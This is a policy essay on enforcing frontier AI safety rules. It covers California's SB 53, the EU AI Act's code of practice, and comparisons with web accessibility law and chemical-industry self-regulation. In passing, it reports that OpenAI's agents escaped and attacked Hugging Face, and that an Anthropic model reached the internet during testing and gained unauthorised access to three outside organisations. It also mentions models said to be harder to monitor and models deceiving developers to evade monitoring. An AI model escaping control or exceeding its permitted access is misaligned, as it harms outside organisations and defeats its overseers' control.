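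Supporters consider this sensible while the science is young. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, warns that lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. The companies also have most of the technical expertise. (Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.) AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, although the think tank generally favours light regulation.

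The evidence argument is good, but it depends on someone checking the evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check it and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough".

The frameworks may also set weak standards, even if states enforce them in full. CSIS cites a rating by the organisation SaferAI in which the best company scored 34% for the maturity of its risk management. CSIS also points to Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict its Mythos model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. No authority could have compelled that decision, and SB 53 would have required it only if Anthropic's own framework did.

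### Did the law make companies promise less?

SB 53's fines give companies another reason to promise less. In the best-known case of a company weakening a commitment, Anthropic removed its promise to pause on 24 February 2026, 54 days after SB 53 took effect.

It isn't clear from the timing that the law caused Anthropic's change. If Anthropic had mainly feared enforcement, it would have had good reason to rewrite the policy before the law took effect on 1 January, three months after Newsom signed it. Anthropic also gave other reasons for the change. In April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the law, OpenAI gave itself the right to adjust its requirements in response to a less careful competitor.

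The episode shows how little SB 53 restrains a company that openly weakens its commitments. Even if the pause was part of a framework that California could enforce, Anthropic only had to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, and it published both at once.

SB 53 also does not stop companies from keeping a voluntary framework separate from the one they publish to comply with the law. OpenAI has had two frameworks since May 2026, one of which explains how its practices fit California's statute and the EU's code. A company could put its more ambitious goals in the voluntary document and only what it is sure of achieving in the required one. The ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk would still apply to both.

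### The first year in California

The Midas Project made the first public accusation within weeks, in a complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Attorney General Rob Bonta does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 since then. When he sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, he relied mainly on much older California laws.

The attack by OpenAI's escaped agents looked like exactly what SB 53 was for. Yet the state said that it did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition of a critical safety incident suggests why. It has four parts:

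- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

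The agents do not appear to have injured anyone, which rules out the first and third parts. The second depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which sets thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The last part comes closest to applying, since Bonta alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. But agents can escape unnoticed without deceiving anyone, and this part also requires the incident to show a greater risk of catastrophe.

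The drafters foresaw this kind of event, since the law's list of catastrophic behaviour includes both autonomous cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's control. But they tied the duty to report mainly to the damage, so an escape that hurts nobody can go unreported. Airlines, by contrast, have to report near-collisions, because investigators can learn from an accident that almost happened. New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadline would not by itself have helped. Illinois defines a critical safety incident in much the same way, and a shorter deadline makes no difference to an event outside that definition.

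A company can commit a violation even in an incident it does not have to report. If OpenAI failed to carry out monitoring that its published framework promised, Bonta could seek a penalty regardless of how much damage the agents did. He would have to find the promise in the framework itself, whereas his November complaint relies on OpenAI's internal policies and its public assurances about testing.

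In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Wiener thought Newsom should have signed the original bill.

The lack of enforcement cases is weak evidence about how well companies are complying, because the incident reports are confidential, the first annual summary is not due until 2027, and California's SB 53 does not require audits of frameworks. Newsom has since signed legislation on independent audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

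### Attempts at preemption

Congress could preempt the state laws, either by replacing them with a federal one or by simply forbidding them. In 2025 it considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus*, counts two failed legislative attempts in all. A president can't normally preempt state law by executive order. President Trump's December 2025 order instead set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override the states. By June it was reportedly considering a deal in which technology companies would support a package of online safety bills in return for some preemption, which R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills*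 (2026) urged them to reject.

The administration has become more interested in safety since Anthropic announced Mythos. An executive order in June created a process for companies to give the government access to new models before release, but participation is voluntary.

Two proposals from the same month would keep much of what the state laws require. The draft Great American AI Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would impose the same core duties as the state laws and preempt state laws on AI development for three years. A leading developer, apparently OpenAI, suggested a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would copy the laws of California, New York and Illinois and then preempt them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

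Such a law would save companies little at first, because the three state laws are already nearly the same. It would help them more by protecting them from future state laws. It could also take enforcement away from the three states' attorneys general. If Congress gave the job to a single federal agency and that agency did nothing, no one would enforce the duty to follow a framework.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to go well beyond the state laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of November 2026, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could also block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Both measures would limit companies regardless of what their own frameworks promised,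 though Amodei opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term usually describes an industry shaping regulation for its own benefit, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The worry is reasonable when a leading company proposes the rules for its own industry, but how far it applies depends on who has to comply. The state laws exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from most duties, and Congress could do the same. A waiting period would also hurt the leading companies most, at least in the short run, because their rivals could use the time to catch up.

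### California's proposed limits on self-improvement

On 7 December 2026, Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would set an external limit on AI companies. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI companies can devote to recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter, and companies would have to produce independently verified monthly safety reports. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the wider legislative package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems. The shutdown plans resemble the "kill switch", one of the most controversial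 parts of SB 1047.

A company could not loosen such a cap by editing its own framework, but the state would need a workable definition of self-improvement. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, and a model that fixes a bug in a training program has in a small way helped build its successor. A definition that included all such work would cover much of what these companies do, while one limited to projects that a company labels as self-improvement would again let the company decide how far the law applied to it.

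## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Unlike the three state laws, the EU's AI Act sets companies' duties itself, in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. A company that refuses to sign the code must still meet the duties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't, but by early December it had not announced a fine or opened formal proceedings.

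### Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 of the Act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. These companies, which the Act calls providers, must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties apply regardless of the company's revenue.

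Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

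Article 55 is binding but imprecise, much like the American disability law when courts apply it to websites. An engineer can't tell from the words "assess and mitigate" which tests to run or how small a risk has to be. The code of practice is meant to answer such questions.

### The safety and security chapter

Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025). Nearly 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others contributed, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties began to apply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern Article 53, and its third chapter, on safety and security, concerns Article 55.

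Under the third chapter, a signatory first writes a safety and security framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must then assess each model for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the signatory defines tiers based on what the model can do, tests the model, and decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests missed something. In most cases, outside evaluators must also test the model.

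The signatory must then adopt safeguards against misuse and secure the model's weights against the kinds of attacker listed in its framework. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report on the model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

The deadline for the first incident report depends on the harm. It is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

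Most of this would have been familiar to the companies that already had frameworks.

| Part of the chapter | What companies had already pledged | What the chapter adds |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | To publish one (Seoul, 2024) | An unredacted copy for the AI Office |
| Risk assessment | To test for dangerous capabilities and set thresholds | Four compulsory risks and a safety margin |
| Mitigations | To use safeguards and protect model weights | A report to the AI Office before release |
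| Incident reports | To share information about risks with governments | Fixed deadlines |

The chapter also contains something close to a promise to pause. A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic removed a similar promise from its own policy in February 2026, but it has signed the code. Anthropic still judges first whether the risks are acceptable, as it does under its own policy, but under the code the AI Office can disagree and can rely on Article 55, which Anthropic cannot change.

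### Who signed and who did not

The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Mistral had missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework, so at least one company committed to more under the code than it had done before.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. It must therefore show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the transparency and copyright duties (European Commission, 2025).

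Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign any part of the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the list of signatories either.

A provider that has not signed must prove to the Commission that it meets the same duties in another way. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the provider compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps, and warns that the provider may receive more requests for information. Meta could submit its existing safety framework as part of its proof, but it would have to show that the framework satisfies Article 55.

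So the code may influence companies that rejected it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes that the AI Office expects them to have signed the code or to comply with "its three chapters another way". That expectation goes a little beyond the Act, which requires companies to comply with its own articles, not the code's chapters. American plaintiffs use WCAG similarly, as the obvious standard for judging compliance with a legal duty that does not mention it.

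### What a signature is worth

The main legal benefit of signing is that a company may rely on the code to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a company loses this benefit for any chapter it opts out of. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the code, so they have less to explain than a company that uses its own methods. If the Commission fines a signatory, it must take the company's commitments under the code into account.

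A harmonised standard has more legal effect than the code because it gives a presumption of conformity, which the code does not. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, describes the legal effect of codes of practice as "limited" for this reason.

Suppose a signatory carries out every test in the safety chapter, releases its model and then discovers that the model can help with a type of cyberattack that the tests missed. The company can offer its test records as evidence that it assessed the risk properly, but the Commission can still find that the assessment fell short of Article 55. If a harmonised standard had required the same tests, the Commission would have to presume that the company had complied, and could find a breach only by rebutting that presumption. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet.

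The same amending law removed one way the code could have gained more legal force. Under the original Act, the Commission could formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Now it only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. Legislators reasoned that a text with so little legal effect did not need formal approval.

### The power to fine

Providers of new models have had to meet these duties since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office spent the year in "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and still prefers these as a first step, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

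Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers and access to their models for testing, and to order providers to reduce risks. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, according to its annual report. If the Commission counted the whole group's revenue, the maximum fine would be $10.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove 10,500 violations, each serious enough for the full penalty, to reach the same total. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so the actual fine could be lower. A fine of 1% of the maximum would still be $105 million, or 105 times the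 most California could impose for a single violation.

The Commission is the only authority that can enforce these duties. Businesses that build on a model can report its provider through a dedicated channel, and the provider's own workers can use a confidential whistleblower tool. The Act gives neither them nor anyone else a right to sue a provider for breaking Article 55, and there is no equivalent of the associations that took the French supermarkets to court.

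### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but the Commission did not say which companies received them.

By then it had two serious incidents to ask about. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the post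 appeared.

In September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

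On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers doubt that the Commission can act. Stanciuc reports an opposing argument, from people familiar with the matter, that the incidents may reveal a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this argument some support because it mentions risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use, but a court would have to reconcile this with the exemption, which also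 mentions development. If the lawyers are right, the EU will be in much the same position as California, whose law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

The Commission also has to check what companies tell it. Three civil society groups, joined by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, warned in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. According to Uuk, they also called on the EU to develop its own capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office had 140 staff in June 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández.

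### The AI Omnibus

The amending law of July 2026, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed a different part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" AI systems. The rules for systems such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

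The EU justified the delay mainly by arguing that the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office was their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

In September 2025, 31 organisations urged the Commission not to delay the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *NGOs and civil society urge European Commission not to postpone implementation*. That month, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, also opposed a delay, as MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* reports. The Commission proposed a delay two months later.

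The lack of standards was a real problem, and it is also why Denmark has held back from enforcing the European Accessibility Act. But besides giving companies more time, the delay exempts any system on the market before the new date unless its design later changes significantly, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. A company that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 and doesn't change the design can keep selling it to private employers indefinitely without meeting the high-risk rules. Under the old date, the tool would have had to comply from its first day on sale. The American postponement for government websites had a similar effect on old documents.

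The Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models in place. The arguments for delay were weaker for these duties because companies already had a code to follow and the Commission did not have to wait for 27 national authorities.

It also gave the AI Office more power over the same companies. The Office is now the only supervisor of most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose developer also built the underlying model. If a company under investigation over such a system offers commitments to fix the problem, the Office can make them binding by decision. A company that breaks them faces a fine and further penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the breach continues. The original Act already let the Commission make commitments binding when the provider of a model with systemic risk offers them to address that risk. The procedure resembles an American consent decree, except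 that the regulator issues the order and a court is involved only if the company challenges it.

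## Which conditions for enforcement AI shares with accessibility, and which it lacks

A blind customer who cannot use an American shop's website can sue under a law that is usually older than the site. If she wins, the shop pays her lawyer, and the judge can use a public standard to decide what to order. Frontier AI has only some of these conditions. But regulators need to watch only a handful of AI companies instead of millions of websites, an advantage that accessibility never had.

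| Condition | Accessibility | Frontier AI | What stands in for it in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older law that creates the duty | Yes, in the United States | Partly: deception, negligence and nuisance law | New laws in three states and the EU |
| Identifiable people harmed now, who can sue | Yes | Rarely, for catastrophic risks | Attorneys general and the European Commission |
| Losing companies pay the plaintiff's lawyers | Yes, in the United States | Seldom | Public budgets |
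| A public, testable standard from an outside body | Yes, WCAG | No | Company frameworks, the EU code, general management standards |
| An organised constituency | Yes | Partly | Watchdog groups, evaluators, employees |
| Few companies to supervise | No | Yes | |
| Harm that recurs and can be repaired | Yes | Only for lesser harms | Tests before release, incident reports |
| A standard that ages slowly | Yes | No | Frequent revision, mostly by the companies |

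### Old duties and missing plaintiffs

Congress has never amended the ADA to mention the online world, as Taylor Wessing's *Website and digital accessibility in the USA* points out, but courts could apply it to websites because the duty to serve disabled customers already existed. AI's nearest equivalents are the laws on deception, negligence and public nuisance. Mueller and Yoo add the laws against discrimination in hiring, housing and lending, which apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. They see these laws as one reason voluntary standards can work for AI, since a company can cite compliance with a widely accepted standard as evidence that it acted reasonably.

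That is plausible for some harms. A job applicant turned down by a biased program has a claim right away. But nobody has a comparable claim when a developer skips testing whether its model can help someone make biological weapons. Skipping the test injures no one unless an attack follows, and by then a lawsuit is too late to prevent it.

An existing legal duty helps make a voluntary commitment binding, but it isn't essential. The EU had no general disability law covering goods and services, so it passed new legislation. It has now done the same for AI, as have California, New York and Illinois. However, an outside standard supplied the detail for the ADA's duty, while the detail in the state AI laws comes from each company's own framework.

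The lack of plaintiffs is harder to remedy. Guillermo Robles could show a court that he had been personally harmed because he had tried and failed to order a pizza from Domino's. Federal courts require a personal injury of this kind, and someone who fears an engineered pandemic has no injury that sets them apart from everyone else. State attorneys general can sue without having been injured themselves, which helps explain why states have brought so many of the suits over AI companies' safety claims.

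The Progressive Policy Institute (2025), a think tank, wants to leave enforcement to the states. It calls private rights of action for AI "vigilante actions" and argues that state law enforcement officers already have the tools they need. The accessibility record partly supports this view, since a few law firms and repeat plaintiffs file many of the suits. But private suits continued in years when the Justice Department did little about websites. If California's attorney general does not enforce SB 53, nobody else can seek penalties under it.

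Congress could also restrict private suits over websites. Mondaq's *Bill introduced to curb ADA online accessibility lawsuits* describes a bill that would give the Justice Department 360 days to investigate a complaint and decide whether there was a violation. The bill appears to let people sue only after the Department has found a violation.

Disability World's *US private-enforcement litigation* calls the American system "fundamentally litigation-driven". Plaintiffs cannot recover damages under Title III, so few lawyers would take a case if the losing company did not have to pay their fees. In AI injury cases, lawyers can take a share of the damages. A suit over a skipped test might produce no damages to share, although California courts can award fees to plaintiffs who enforce an important public right. According to Winshell, California gave up liability provisions on the way to passing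 SB 53.

AI may be making lawyers less necessary in accessibility suits. Deque's *The rise of AI-powered pro se lawsuits* cites Seyfarth's finding that federal Title III suits by people without a lawyer rose 40% in 2025. Deque sells accessibility services, but the trend is plausible because a chatbot can help draft a complaint and the plaintiff already knows what went wrong on the website. A chatbot would help much less in a suit against an AI developer, because outsiders can't see the developer's test records.

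### Civil rights and risk regulation

One objection to the comparison is that accessibility is a civil right, while AI safety is about managing risk. The ADA protects each person, so a shop can't defend an inaccessible checkout by showing that 99% of its customers manage to pay, though it can plead undue burden. A safety regulator decides how much risk the public should accept in return for a technology's benefits, and no individual is entitled to a particular decision.

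This is a good reason not to expect an AI version of the Domino's case, but it matters less for the other ways WCAG became binding. Section 508 works through government purchasing, and the European Accessibility Act regulates online shops much as the EU regulates products. The AI Act has a similar structure, so European accessibility law is probably a better guide to frontier AI than American lawsuits are.

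A more serious difference is that accessibility failures can be repaired, whereas nobody can recall an engineered pathogen or a stolen copy of a model. A court order to fix a website may arrive years late, but it restores access from then on. British monitors could write to a public body and test its site again later.

A regulator can also learn little from rare harms about which developers are careful. If each of eight developers had a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, there would be one catastrophe every 125 years on average. A developer ten times as likely as the others to cause one would still have a 99% chance of avoiding it in a given year, so its record would usually look no worse than theirs.

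Regulators therefore have to rely on pre-release tests and reports of smaller incidents. The attack on Hugging Face had some of the effect of a major lawsuit, since it led OpenAI to ask California for a stronger law. But the existing law had not required anyone to report the attack, and nobody can control how bad the next incident will be.

### Who writes the standard

WCAG 2.2 is now also an international standard, ISO/IEC 40500:2025, which institutions can cite in their purchasing rules, according to *A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials* (2026).

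AI also has voluntary outside standards, and they are already gaining legal force, as WCAG did. The best known are the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations should manage AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* reports that state legislatures increasingly refer to them. Following them can affect whether a court finds a company negligent, how much it pays in punitive damages and what defences it has against a regulator.

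But these standards mostly describe how to organise risk management. Mueller and Yoo note that NIST's framework leaves out many technical questions and was never meant to cover them. A developer could follow it carefully and still have no external standard for how much help with a biological weapon is too much, whereas WCAG sets a minimum contrast ratio for text.

WCAG is also free to read, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 costs 199 Swiss francs, or about $250. Independent experts and civil society groups can usually help write the ISO standards only through national bodies, each with its own membership rules. Mueller and Yoo favour private standards but consider these major shortcomings. They suggest requiring agreement within each class of participants. Otherwise, if civil society groups made up 15% of a standards body and most of them objected to a text, the other 85% could still declare a consensus.

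Their article does not discuss web accessibility, but WCAG's history supports their view that an open private body can write a good standard. Tim Berners-Lee and other web developers started W3C in the mid-1990s because they were tired of the slow pace at an older internet standards body. W3C's guidelines outlasted Target's private rules and the US Access Board's own version.

The history gives much less support to leaving adoption voluntary. Mueller and Yoo expect the threat of regulation to push companies towards strict standards, yet European governments missed their own voluntary accessibility targets for about a decade. Part of the reason, according to the article, is that companies readily adopt standards that make products work together, but a standard against bias, for example, costs money and may bring no immediate return. A laptop that doesn't follow the Wi-Fi standard can't connect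 to the network, so its maker has a strong reason to comply. A web page with pale grey text still loads, and a model still answers questions if its developer skipped a safety test, so their makers have less reason to comply.

### An organised constituency

In April 2026, the Justice Department postponed its website rule for state and local governments. Three days later, Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind, and the lawyer Eve Hill published an objection, *DOJ Delay Of ADA Web Rule Undermines Equal Access* (Riccobono and Hill, 2026). The Federation sued the following month. It could respond this quickly because it already had lawyers, as well as members who could describe the government websites they could not use.

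India has similar groups. The disability rights group Mission Accessibility, for example, combines lawsuits, complaints to regulators and practical testing (Ravishankar, 2025). In 2024 it helped Urban Company, which sells home services, redesign its app so that blind customers could book through it. In *Building An Inclusive Digital Future*, an essay written for the AI Impact Summit that India was to host in February 2026, Ravishankar recommends a similar combination for AI: enforceable standards, accessibility conditions in government purchasing, regular audits, and the involvement of disabled people in designing and testing products.

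This makes sense for AI services that assess loan applicants or give medical advice, because disabled users can find many of the faults themselves. Ravishankar does not discuss catastrophic risks, and the approach would be harder to apply to them. A blind tester can find an unlabelled button in minutes, but an ordinary user has no practical way to tell whether an AI model would evade its developer's control.

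India's record is also weaker than the essay suggests. By the essay's own figures, only around 95 central government websites were fully accessible. India's Supreme Court had ordered binding digital standards in the Raturi case, but a year after the essay appeared, they were apparently still in draft.

For frontier AI, watchdogs such as the Midas Project, evaluators such as METR and the companies' own employees do some of the work that disability organisations do for accessibility. They often know more about the technology than the public does, but they lack either the independence or the access they need. METR depends on companies for access, and SB 53 protects only some of the employees who might report a problem. Unlike disability organisations, none of them represents a large group of people who encounter the harm every day.

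### A few rich companies

Another objection, which has a lot of truth in it, is that AI should be much easier to police than the web. A few wealthy companies train the most capable models, and they can afford safeguards that would bankrupt a small shop. Lawsuits reach only a tiny fraction of websites each year, but a public agency could inspect every large frontier developer.

However, it would need enough people who understand the technology, and Mueller and Yoo cite private-sector salaries of up to $800,000 for new AI PhDs. With so few defendants, there will also be fewer court rulings and settlements for other companies to learn from.

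The chemical industry shows that even well-resourced companies may not improve under a voluntary programme. A 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989 the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that its members had to join, with ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. Each company set its own targets, as an AI developer with a safety framework does, and reported on its own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

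In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members of the programme with non-members, using federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, and after 1990 members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm.

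The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members' emissions might have concluded that Responsible Care worked. A similar mistake is possible with AI if a company's safeguards improve for reasons unrelated to its pledge.

Companies that join a programme may differ from those that don't in ways that also affect pollution. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger accounted for this using pressures on a company's other plants. Strict local rules in New Jersey, for example, might persuade a company to join without directly changing what its Louisiana plant emits. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found no reduction from membership in pollution intensity (pollution relative to a plant's size). In some versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7 to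 9% higher.

But the same researchers found that the programme reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. A different statistical method gave an estimate of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. One possible reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. AI developers have a similar reason to protect their models from theft, but much of the damage from an AI-assisted attack would fall on others.

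From 2005 the programme's members had to obtain third-party certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant average effect on accidents across 1,136 plants. This result does not rule out a benefit, but it is a reason to be cautious about how much audits like those in the Illinois law can achieve on their own.

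King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body that an earlier researcher had credited with greatly reducing the risk of nuclear accidents. The Institute covered fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and twice gave the Commission its own assessment of a plant. In one case, the Commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties.

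Like the nuclear industry, frontier AI has few companies, but they compete much more strongly. The European Commission comes closest to the nuclear regulator's role because it can have a model withdrawn, but it had not used that power by early December 2026. Supervising a few companies is cheaper than supervising many, but it still requires someone with enough knowledge and authority.

### Can the rules keep up?

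A third objection is that AI moves too fast for a process that took accessibility decades, but parts of that process were quick. The US Access Board put much of WCAG's lowest level into federal standards within about 19 months. In AI, California's SB 53 began to apply 27 months after the first AI safety framework took effect. Tech Policy Press' *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid* describes how social media companies voluntarily adopted measures, such as systems for handling users' complaints, that India and the EU later made compulsory.

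Keeping a rule current after it becomes law is harder. In *Safe on Paper*, the blogger pawn002 describes this problem from inside the US government. Contrast Chaser, pawn002's tool for choosing readable colours, spread to several federal agencies. It used WCAG's contrast formula, which pawn002 criticises for passing some text that people with low vision can't read. One reason is that the formula ignores the thickness of the letters, so thin and heavy letters in the same grey get the same ratio.

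A newer method, APCA, takes more of human vision into account than WCAG does, but a team that used it instead could break federal rules. To add APCA to the tool as unofficial guidance, the author had to persuade colleagues responsible for work speed, legal liability and consistent regulation. The W3C subgroup that considered APCA for WCAG 3 has since become inactive.

The essay warns that the same thing could happen to AI safety tests, because once contracts and policies cite a particular benchmark, replacing it means changing all of those documents. The author proposes expiry dates for standards, proof that tests catch the failures they are meant to catch, and places on working groups for the people affected. American law already has a procedure that could provide such places, called negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency drafts a rule together with the groups concerned. *Reviving Negotiated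 Rulemaking for an Accessible Internet* proposes bringing it back for web accessibility.

The warning is sensible, but most popular home pages fail even the existing contrast test, so an ageing formula is not the main reason websites are hard to read. WCAG's stability also helped make it enforceable. If a standard expired before its replacement was ready, there could be nothing to enforce, as happened in India when the Supreme Court struck down the old rule. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Websites and Software Applications Accessibility Act of 2025* (2025) includes a gentler alternative, periodic review.

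Outdated rules are a bigger problem for AI than for accessibility. Anthropic's quick biology tests stopped being informative once its models passed most of them. Mueller and Yoo point to the computing thresholds that decide which models a law covers. In January 2025, within months of Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched advanced Western ones with much less training computation. SB 53 still uses the same threshold as the vetoed bill.

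Rushing to write a standard is also risky. In the 1980s many governments backed Open Systems Interconnection, a set of networking standards that an international body had planned in detail before anyone knew what would work. Simpler internet protocols that engineers had already tested came into general use instead. Mueller and Yoo conclude that standards bodies must balance speed against the risk of locking in the wrong answer.

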